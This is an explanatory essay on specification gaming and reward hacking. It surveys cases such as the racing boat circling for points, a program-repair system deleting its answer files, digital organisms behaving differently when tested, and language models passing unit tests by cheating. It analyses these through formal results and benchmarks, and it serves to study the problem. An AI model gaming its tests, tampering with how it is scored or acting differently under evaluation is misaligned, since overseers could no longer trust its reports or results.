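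One agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For a reason Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know, the game didn't advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent's score climbed to nearly a million points. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000.

The trick was less reliable than that score suggests. It seems to have turned up in only one of three training runs. That run averaged 263,242 points, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Even the successful agent scored poorly in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in how long it stood idle at the start. The bug itself is real, since Kotaku reports that human players have reproduced it in tool-assisted runs of the game.

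The agent in Elevator Action was more like the boat, because it apparently didn't need to exploit a bug. It was supposed to work its way through the floors of a building. *Specification Gaming Examples*, citing a 2019 paper by Toromanoff and colleagues, reports that it instead stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over, for a small reward each time.

An agent can also find a repeatable source of points and fail to exploit it fully. In the game Alien, one of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and collected points for killing them, but it couldn't tell when its invincibility ran out.

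### Measurements that miss the difference

The flipped Lego block comes from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues. Their measurement failed because, if the two blocks are equally tall, the red block's underside is one block's height above the table whether the block is standing on the blue one or lying upside down on the table. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

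In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks controlling their joints. To get creatures that moved well on land, he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues describe how the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

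Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jump, and had to change his measurement too. At first he scored the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that got about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so that a tower would gain nothing by standing still. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better. These had a heavy head on a long thin pole and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

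In another example, someone who posts on Twitter as Custard Smingleigh connected a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner to a neural network, rewarding it for speed and penalising it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back. *Specification Gaming Examples* gives the tweet as the original source and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on.

### Faults in the simulated world

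Sims also evolved swimmers, and some of them moved through the water at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which calculates a body part's next position by assuming that its speed stays the same until then. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but add up quickly for fast ones.

For example, suppose a limb swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with no resistance, and the simulator updates it 100 times a second. The simplest Euler method multiplies the energy of the swing at every update by

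1 + (ωΔ*t*)²,

where Δ*t* is the time between updates and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second. If the limb takes about three seconds per swing, its energy grows by roughly 4 percent a second, which the designer may never notice. If it swings ten times as fast, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second. A creature that twitches can therefore use energy that its muscles never supplied.

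Nick Cheney's soft robots exploited a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator took shorter time steps for robots with more cells, on the theory that large bodies were less stable. Lehman and colleagues explain that the robots shrank to a few cells and so got long time steps, which let their lowest cells sink into the ground between one step and the next. When the simulator detected this, it pushed the cells out with some force, and the robots vibrated across the floor.

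The hide-and-seek agents that OpenAI published in 2019 are a reinforcement learning case. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes OpenAI's description of several of their tricks. Because the agents moved by applying a force to themselves and could grab a box while standing on it, seekers "surfed" on boxes to the hiders. Seekers also learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.

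Physical equipment can have similar loopholes. The list includes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. It instead designed a radio that picked up such a signal from nearby computers.

### Tampering with the test

GenProg repairs programs by evolving altered versions of them and favouring those that pass the most tests. In one experiment, the test compared each version's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. Lehman and colleagues report that one of them had deleted the text files, after which the test gave full marks to that version and all the others.

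This seems to fit Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering, since the program changed the process that scored it. But the statement in *Goal Misgeneralisation* that GenProg "learned to delete the target output file" is probably an overstatement. If every version got a perfect score once the files were gone, the version that deleted them gained no advantage over its rivals, so selection would not have favoured deletion, and it may have happened only once, by chance.

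GenProg's other exploits did not interfere with the test. To repair a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Krakovna cites Westley Weimer's 2013 paper as the source for the sorting and deletion cases, and Weimer is also one of Lehman's co-authors.

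Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently when he tested them. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that outpaced its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. When Ofria made the inputs random so that the organisms couldn't recognise the test, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test and an even chance of reproducing faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking each family line in the main environment and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

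### Avoiding the task

Tom Murphy's program PlayFun played Nintendo games by searching for button presses that improved its measure of progress. In Tetris, according to Kotaku, it dropped pieces at random as fast as it could, because each one added a few points. Just before the final piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed, because a paused game can't be lost. The list's source for this case is a 2013 paper by Murphy.

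*Goal Misgeneralisation* has a similar case from a 2019 talk by Chew, who applied a version of AlphaGo to noughts and crosses. The penalty for a loss equalled the reward for a win. Passing was a legal move, and the program learned to pass forever. This makes sense for a player likely to lose more often than it wins, since an endless game scores zero.

In the game Road Runner, an agent trained by Saunders and colleagues in 2017 killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. This could have raised its score if it then replayed part of the first level, where it already knew how to earn points, instead of entering the second, where it usually did badly.

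### Cases where another player is the means

A few agents on the list gained by doing something to an opponent or getting it to do something. Another of the Q\*bert agents waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent points, and the agent kept repeating this.

The two main accounts disagree about why the trick worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the enemy's death to gain another. Lehman and colleagues write that a known bug kept the game from counting the agent's death as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so carelessness by outsiders doesn't explain the contradiction. A recording that showed the number of lives would show which account is right. If the first is, the agent used the ordinary scoring rules much as the boat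 did.

The noughts-and-crosses tournament in Risto Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate class in Texas produced a clearer case of harm to opponents. Players had to get five in a row on an infinite board. One student's evolved neural network could choose squares extremely far away, and it won many games by doing so immediately. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited.

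If an opponent stored a square board using one byte per square, and the network moved a million squares away along both axes, the opponent would need a trillion bytes, tens of thousands of times the memory of a typical home computer in 1997. The list describes such moves as invalid, though it is unclear what rule they broke on an infinite board.

PlayFun did something similar in an ice hockey game, according to a video Murphy published in 2014. When it was about to lose, it forced a draw by exploiting a bug that made an opposing player disappear. In a strategy game studied by Salge and colleagues in 2008, losing programs were more likely to be eliminated from the evolving population, and several evolved ways to crash the game.

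Kurach and colleagues' 2019 football agent exploited a rule of the game rather than a bug. It was supposed to score with only the goalkeeper to beat. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, it kicked the ball out of play, so the goalkeeper had to throw it back in and left the agent a clear shot. Many people would call this clever football. It is also one of the few cases of this kind from reinforcement learning, along with the hiders who took away the seekers' ramps.

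Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko fits least well. In the early 1980s it won the Trillion Credit Squadron competition two years running by designing fleets that exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, it spent its trillion credits on a huge number of ships that couldn't move or defend themselves. That loophole was in how a player could build a fleet, not in anything an opponent did. *Goal Misgeneralisation* describes the intended goal as winning within the "spirit of the game", and without that phrase Eurisko did what Lenat wanted.

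Lehman and colleagues class one case of deception as an unexpected but valid solution. Sara Mitri and her co-workers evolved small robots that looked for food, avoided poison and could switch on a blue light. When some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison. This case does not appear in either copy of Krakovna's list.

Neither copy of the catalogue includes a racing agent that won by ramming or blocking. Both omit Gran Turismo Sophy and the evolved cars that made competitors crash into walls. The version of the boat story in which the agent obstructs its opponents therefore doesn't seem to come from confusion with another racing entry.

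### How good is the evidence for each case?

The cases from Lehman and colleagues have the great advantage of being told by the people who ran the experiments. Sims, Weimer, Miikkulainen, Ofria and Krcah are all co-authors. Still, some of them were describing work more than twenty years old, and the paper is a self-described collection of "greatest hits". Lehman and colleagues usually don't say how many runs they did or how many went wrong.

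Other entries have much weaker sources. In the 2024 copy, the original source is a YouTube video for three entries, a tweet for the Roomba, and a comment on the forum Hacker News for a program that supposedly identified images by where they were stored on a disk. A video is good evidence of what an agent did, but it can't show what the agent was rewarded for. The Roomba entry has nothing to check. The story is plausible, since the reward it describes would favour driving backwards, but it could easily have been invented. The entry is missing from the longer copy.

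At least one supposed exploit may be normal play. In 2018, Salimans and Chen trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, and it learned to make a key reappear. They attributed this to a flaw in the emulator, the software that runs the game. Krakovna's entry includes a warning that the reappearing key may be an intentional feature of the game.

The summaries also contain mistakes. Krakovna says the 1990s bicycle circled its goal, but its creators wrote that it circled its starting point. In the 2024 copy, an entry about an evolution game describes creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves. In the longer copy, that entry describes creatures that ate their young, which belongs to a different program from 1994. Mistakes like these rarely affect whether gaming took place, but they can hide why the agent was rewarded for it. Circling the starting point shows much more clearly that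 nobody had penalised the bicycle for riding away from the goal.

A few entries may not be specification gaming. Krakovna wanted to include behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Yet the longer copy includes Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insisted to a user that a past date was still in the future. The entry lists predicting the next word as the misspecified goal, but nothing in it shows that the chatbot found a loophole, and the chatbot may simply have been wrong.

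### What the list can't count

The longer copy labels most entries by the kind of system involved.

| Kind of system | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary or genetic algorithms | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning with other rewards | 24 |
| Language models | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model learned from people | 5 |
| PlayFun | 3 |
| Other | 4 |

Of the catalogue's 69 entries, 29 are labelled as reinforcement learning, including the robot hand that fooled its human judge. Any method that maximises a score can go wrong if a flipped block scores the same as a stacked one, but methods differ in which loopholes they find. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw significant differences between the solutions that evolution strategies and reinforcement learning found in Atari games. When they ran OpenAI's more specialised evolution strategy on Q\*bert three times, its best run averaged 12,775 points,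 so it evidently never used the million-point bug. An evolutionary case is therefore good evidence that a specification had a loophole, but weaker evidence that a reinforcement learning agent would have found it.

The list also doesn't show how common gaming is, because it doesn't count the experiments without it. Researchers trained an enormous number of agents over the several decades it covers, and it would look much the same whether one experiment in ten involved gaming or one in ten thousand. People submit the funniest stories, so the list overstates how ingenious a typical case is. Lehman and colleagues observe that scientific papers normally report only the final, successful experiments, so the list probably omits most cases.

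The catalogue collects clever exploits, so it leaves out agents that get stuck on a poor strategy, although these may well be the more common kind of failure. In the Atari experiments, most of the agents evolved to play Seaquest dived to the bottom of the sea, fired left and right, and died when their oxygen ran out. Their strategy was poor but hard to improve by small changes.

Krakovna has a good argument for collecting cases anyway. People who hear about one loophole tend to reply that the designer could easily have closed it, but that reply is much less convincing after fifty different loopholes. The argument depends on how varied the cases are, not how common. They give a designer good reason to expect loopholes that nobody has thought of, but no way to estimate the chance that a particular agent will find one.

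To estimate that chance, researchers would have to choose a set of experiments in advance and examine every trained agent, including the unremarkable ones. Lehman and colleagues suggest the easier step of surveying people who work on digital evolution about how often their results surprise them. They acknowledge that the survey would still rely on self-reports. It would also miss any gaming that nobody noticed, which is a serious gap when the agent's score looks excellent.

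## What do the cases have in common?

Most cases of specification gaming share four conditions. The designers reward a proxy that matches the intended goal on all the behaviour they have imagined. The agent can also behave in ways they have not imagined. Training is a strong enough search to find some behaviour on which the proxy and the goal differ. Finally, the designers see no sign that anything is wrong, because they are measuring the proxy and it is going up.

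People had this problem long before reinforcement learning. Economists call it Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. A philosophy paper, *Against Proxy*, gives the usual wording as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

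Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally, since winning remained a good measure of AlphaGo's play after DeepMind made it the target. A more useful question is which proxies fail, and how hard an agent has to pursue them before they do.

### The boat, the racing car and a poor fit

In CoastRunners, the score rose with progress around the course for anyone who drove the whole race. But a boat could also stay in the lagoon, and the agent learned to circle there, which scored more than racing. The problem didn't show in the score, so somebody had to watch the boat to notice it.

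Sophy meets the first three conditions in much the same way. Its passing reward agreed with good racing as long as the agent gained ground by driving well. But the agent could also gain ground by pushing a rival off line, and through trial and error it found kinds of contact that the blame rules missed. The fourth condition holds only in part, because the collision penalties gave a signal, though it was weakest for the collisions that the agent learned to cause.

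The version of the program-repair system GenProg that deleted the files of correct answers does not fit the pattern well. Comparing a program's output with the correct output was a reasonable test until the deletion made the test disagree with the goal. The search did not favour this trick either, and a sudden run of perfect scores from plainly broken programs is an obvious sign of a problem.

### A definition of a hackable proxy

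Skalse and colleagues turned the idea of disagreement between a proxy and a goal into a formal definition. Take two reward functions, *R*₁ and *R*₂, and write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for the average return that a policy π earns under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

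An agent could switch from one policy to the other and score higher on one reward function but lower on the other. If no two policies in the set allow this, the pair of reward functions is *unhackable*.

The invented boat race from earlier gives an example with three policies. Suppose the designers care about how much of the course the boat completes.

| Policy | Game score | Percentage of course completed |
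|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 300 | 10 |
| Race | 250 | 100 |

The score and the goal are hackable because switching from racing to circling raises the score by 50 points but reduces progress by 90 percentage points. If the designers add a 60-point bonus for finishing, racing earns 310 points. Both measures then rank racing first, circling second and waiting last, so the pair is unhackable on these three policies.

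This protection disappears if the agent can also choose at random. A boat that tossed a coin at the start to decide whether to race or wait would on average score 155 points and complete 50 percent of the course. Circling scores 300 points but completes only 10 percent, so the pair is hackable again.

The designers could try to fix the new problem by reducing the points for circling, but they would have to choose the number exactly. A boat that races one time in ten and otherwise waits scores 31 points on average and completes 10 percent of the course, the same share as a boat that circles. If circling scores more than 31, a boat that races slightly more often than one time in ten can make more progress than the circling boat but score less. If circling scores less than 31, a boat that races slightly less often can make less progress but score more. The only safe option is therefore to give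 every policy points in proportion to its progress, which is the designers' goal expressed in different units.

### How rare unhackable pairs are

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose Π contains every policy that chooses its actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return and so cannot guide training. Adding potential-based shaping to a reward, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged.

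The boat with the coin chooses once, but a policy with fixed probabilities chooses again at every step, so the proof for such policies is harder. It uses the fact that a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. This sum changes smoothly with the probabilities, so some small adjustment to them almost always raises one return and lowers the other.

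The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on what is happening at the current step. It makes no assumption about how the environment works. It still applies if the designers consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

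For any reward function and any finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently, however, Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable partner always exists. It isn't obvious in advance which omissions from a reward are safe. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A reward of 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

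An agent may never find the gaming that a hackable pair allows, so these results are less alarming than they may sound. The definition is also symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable even if its only fault is to undervalue a very good policy that no agent would discover. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They call their definition arguably too strict and suggest that later work should consider how likely training is to reach each policy.

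Researchers can also apply the definition to a much smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in one of its proofs, comparing only the best policy for a repaired reward with a reference policy. The two reward functions are then safe as long as they do not strictly disagree about those two policies. This standard is much easier to meet, but it gives no assurance about what the agent does between those two policies.

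In the grid version of the boat race, whether the reward is hackable depends on which policies are considered. Perfect laps and perfect back-and-forth movement earn the same reward, so those two policies alone do not make the reward hackable. But a boat that drives laps and wastes a few moves earns less than one that goes back and forth perfectly, even though it makes far more progress. The reward is therefore hackable once the set of policies includes imperfect laps like these, and every agent starts training with an imperfect policy.

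*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a very small mistake in the reward is enough to stop an agent from pursuing its final goal. The agent can earn a large reward at that goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything again. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives one-twentieth of the large reward for each step at an intermediate stage. If the final goal is worth 100 points and each return trip takes 50 steps, the agent averages about 2 points a step by finishing and 5 by staying at the intermediate stage, so it does better by never finishing, like the boat in the lagoon.

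### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A hackable proxy could fail in any direction. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) identify a situation in which the direction is predictable. In their model, a person values several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources mean that the features can't all increase forever. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of these features.

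If the robot's optimisation converges, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy rewards, and so get a higher proxy value. The optimisation would therefore not have converged.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about the sum of four values: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table uses an invented starting point and assumes that no value can fall below zero.

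| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the total rises with the proxy, because the system had been giving too little weight to revenue and quality. The total then falls while the proxy keeps rising. A designer who checked the real goal only early on would have good reason to trust the proxy.

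The final state isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest possible level of the omitted features may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions for the loss to be arbitrarily large: an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition often holds when each additional unit of something is worth less than the last or takes more resources to produce.

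Other drivers' interests are an omitted feature of this kind. Suppose the agent and a rival enter a corner with 10 metres of usable width, and each car's benefit is the square root of the width it gets. If they share the corner equally, each car's benefit is about 2.2. If the agent takes all 10 metres, its benefit rises to about 3.2 and its rival's falls to zero. An agent rewarded only for its own progress takes the whole corner, even though the rival loses more than the agent gains. A rule that guarantees every driver a car's width of track would in effect raise the minimum a rival can be left with.

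Sophy's passing reward credited the agent directly for an opponent's losses, which goes further than leaving out the opponent's interests. The boat's score also left out the other boats' interests, but the boat was apparently not competing with them for its targets. Leaving other players' interests out of a reward therefore leads to obstruction mainly when the players compete for something, such as space on the track.

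### Nine flawed rewards

The theorems do not show how often training finds a disagreement. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments. Their agents controlled cars in traffic, set a city's COVID-19 restrictions, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The researchers wrote down a true reward for each environment and built nine flawed proxies. They trained agents on the proxies and evaluated those agents on the true reward.

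The proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used a different measure of the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. One measured the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' abilities mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. As a check, they also varied the length of training in Riverraid, how finely the agent could adjust a car's acceleration in traffic, and how many people the city tested at random for COVID-19. More able agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward.

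| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Did behaviour change abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
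| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, in which the agent adopts a different strategy beyond some network size and its true reward falls sharply. They warn that extrapolating from smaller agents would give little sign of the drop.

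The count of five depends on what one accepts as the true reward. In the COVID-19 case, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored badly only because the true reward included the political damage from imposing rules before people could see the danger. In the glucose case, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so the treatment cost more. Many doctors would probably call that better treatment. The traffic cases are more convincing because almost nobody would defend what the agent did.

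The count may also be too low. Pan and colleagues list the Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement as harmless, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the agent's true reward eventually fell. With the penalty for shooting, larger networks generally flew better and scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so they survived without flying.

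Agents gamed proxies even when the proxy was strongly correlated with the true reward. In most environments the two were clearly correlated over recorded runs, including those of agents that gamed the proxy. The correlation was negative only in the traffic case where speed replaced commute time as the reward.

### The cars that never merged

In the traffic case, cars drive along a highway while others try to join it from a ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent controls the rest. The agent sees the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front and behind. It can only speed its own cars up or slow them down. The designers want short commutes, and they reward high average speed.

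Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that they never merged. Average speed rose because the highway traffic, which greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. Average commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

The more capable agent raised average speed by holding back merging cars that it controlled itself. This helped the traffic on the highway, whereas Sophy obstructed opponents for its own benefit. The agent's reward covered all the traffic, so it had no reason to favour its own cars.

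An invented example shows how average speed can improve while average travel time gets worse. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the two cars merge, everyone averages 27 metres a second and covers a kilometre in about 37 seconds. If they stop, the other 20 cars can drive at 30 metres a second, which raises the average over all 22 cars slightly, to 27.3. But if the two stopped cars wait ten minutes before they set off, the average time for the kilometre, including the wait, rises to about 88 seconds.

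A stopped car lowers the average speed by a fixed amount however long it waits, because its speed cannot fall below zero, but its commute time keeps growing. The two measures usually agree on an ordinary road, where every car keeps moving, so a traffic engineer could use either without noticing the difference.

The smaller networks may have behaved better because they could not represent the stopping strategy, or because training did not find it. Pan and colleagues do not settle this, and they acknowledge that a larger network does not always make a more capable agent. The exact size at which behaviour changes is also uncertain, because their later collection of labelled policies contains only 23 for this case.

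### Do more capable systems game more?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mixed results. Most test language models that write programs. The proxy is a set of tests, and the goal is a program that does what the user asked. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, cheated on 76 percent of tasks in one set, but on only 2.9 percent in another set with simpler problems.

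In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend on 30 large programming tasks that an honest programmer could complete. They compared each model's results on tests it could see with its results on hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two results, though no model's average gap was zero. The gap also grew with the size of the task, and the cutoff for the worst tenth of cases rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length.

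Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. One model was clearly gaming when it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But a weak programmer who honestly tries to build a database may also get each feature to work separately and fail to make them work together. So some of the stronger models' advantage may be ordinary competence.

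The two trends are compatible because greater ability makes it easier both to succeed honestly and to find loopholes. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work could never pass, so additional ability could raise the score only through cheating. In *SpecBench*, a sufficiently good programmer could pass both sets of tests without cheating. The merging cars are closer to *ImpossibleBench*, because the agent could merge but earned less by merging than by stopping.

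Experiments that change how much reward models get from solving tasks as intended support this explanation. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small language models that stopped gaming during training and later resumed. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step, the models resumed gaming sooner. With easier problems, one of the two models never resumed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly reports that, in three puzzle games, most models gamed more often as the puzzles became harder.

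Factors other than ability also affect how much models game their objectives. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, while OpenAI's models improved less. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight language models learned to exploit a flawed reward when trained on it without earlier examples of cheating, and the researchers suggest that size, design and earlier training data all matter. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less gaming in larger models that work with images and text, but the largest still had a reward hacking rate of 11.9 percent with the better of two reward designs.

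There is also no clear trend over time. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found none across the models they tested on a fixed set of programming problems, although Anthropic's reasoning models gamed less in later versions. They caution that the gaming may have moved to harder problems. A model that can solve a problem honestly doesn't need to cheat on it, so a fixed test can show less gaming even if the model would still cheat on problems it couldn't solve.

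Gaming can sometimes be forecast, so the claim that it arrives with little warning also needs some revision. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on a flawed set of tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86 percent. On the complete tests, which it never saw, its pass rate peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. Before gaming became common, the researchers could forecast it by asking the model whether particular solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and why.

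*SimHack* (2026) describes a way to predict, before a training run starts, when detectable gaming will begin. Its predictions held when the model size, learning rate and order of the training problems changed. The method depends on earlier reference runs, so it may be much less useful for a kind of loophole those runs did not contain. Neither method would have been easy to use with the traffic agent, which cannot answer questions about its plans.

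### Does an agent have to want reward in order to game it?

The word "gaming" suggests a player who understands the rules and decides to exploit them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that pursue reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably picks the reward when it must choose between getting the reward and completing the task.

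He starts from the premise that reward during training strengthens whatever computation led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to tidy up. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but it still has no particular reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened any tendency to do so.

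Turner argues that selecting for agents with high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness without making fitness their aim. Training selects equally for reward and for anything that reliably accompanies it. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been.

Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that their conditions do not hold in realistic settings, because they would require an agent to try even actions that could destroy it. In a note added in 2023, he restricted his essay to policy-gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

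His account fits the boat well. Once training stops, the boat's policy usually receives no reward and chooses actions based on what is on the screen. If OpenAI had then made the targets worthless without changing how they looked, the boat would probably have kept circling, because points had already strengthened that habit and the habit didn't require a concept of points.

The boat's behaviour still counts as specification gaming, because Krakovna and colleagues define the term by comparing what the agent does with the stated objective and the intended outcome, without reference to motives. Sims's falling towers belong in the catalogue too, although nobody attributes motives to them. The word "gaming" is a metaphor, and it is harmless if readers do not infer from it that the agent had a plan.

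The objection affects Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory more than Skalse and colleagues'. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually maximises the proxy, which a trained agent may never do. Skalse and colleagues make a much weaker assumption, since they use "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy return. Such a search can find a bad policy whether or not the policy represents reward.

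Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead think about which habits a reward will strengthen. In practice the two approaches overlap. OpenAI would have had to change the boat's score under either approach, because the score determined which habits training strengthened.

An agent's aims matter for predicting what it will do next. If a better source of points appeared outside the lagoon, a boat that pursued points would leave for it, while a boat with a habit of circling might ignore it. Designers would also have more reason to worry about tampering if an agent pursued reward for its own sake, because it could gain from any access to the process that scores it.

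Language models make the question harder because they are trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. Beigi and colleagues show how a model's reasoning about a sorting problem changed during training. At step 40, the model submitted an object coded to compare as equal to anything, and apparently treated this as a correct solution. At step 140, it acknowledged that the object did not sort the list, but submitted it because the tests would accept it.

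That is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by gaming, but it doesn't show that the model valued reward. A model could reason this way because it treats passing the tests as its task. A commenter on Turner's later post, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, doubts that there is a natural line between gaming a specification and pursuing reward. Turner's definition at least suggests an experiment in which a trained system repeatedly chooses between finishing a task for no reward and collecting the reward without finishing the task.

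## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning do the same?

Language models also game their specifications, and since 2025 several groups have measured how often. The rates range from under 1 percent to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, many of these models can answer "no" when asked whether the user would have wanted what they did.

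### How a passing test becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Its developers then train it with reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can mark. For programming tasks, this program usually runs *unit tests*, which call the model's code with particular inputs and check the results against the expected ones. The model is the agent, and its actions are the code it writes and the commands it runs. It might receive a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

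A passing test is a proxy for working code, much as the game score was a proxy for racing. Suppose a user wants a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests check only 7, 8 and 11. A function that answers "prime" for 7 and 11 and "not prime" for everything else passes the tests but is wrong about 13. An honest programmer wouldn't write this function, so the tests may have looked adequate to their author.

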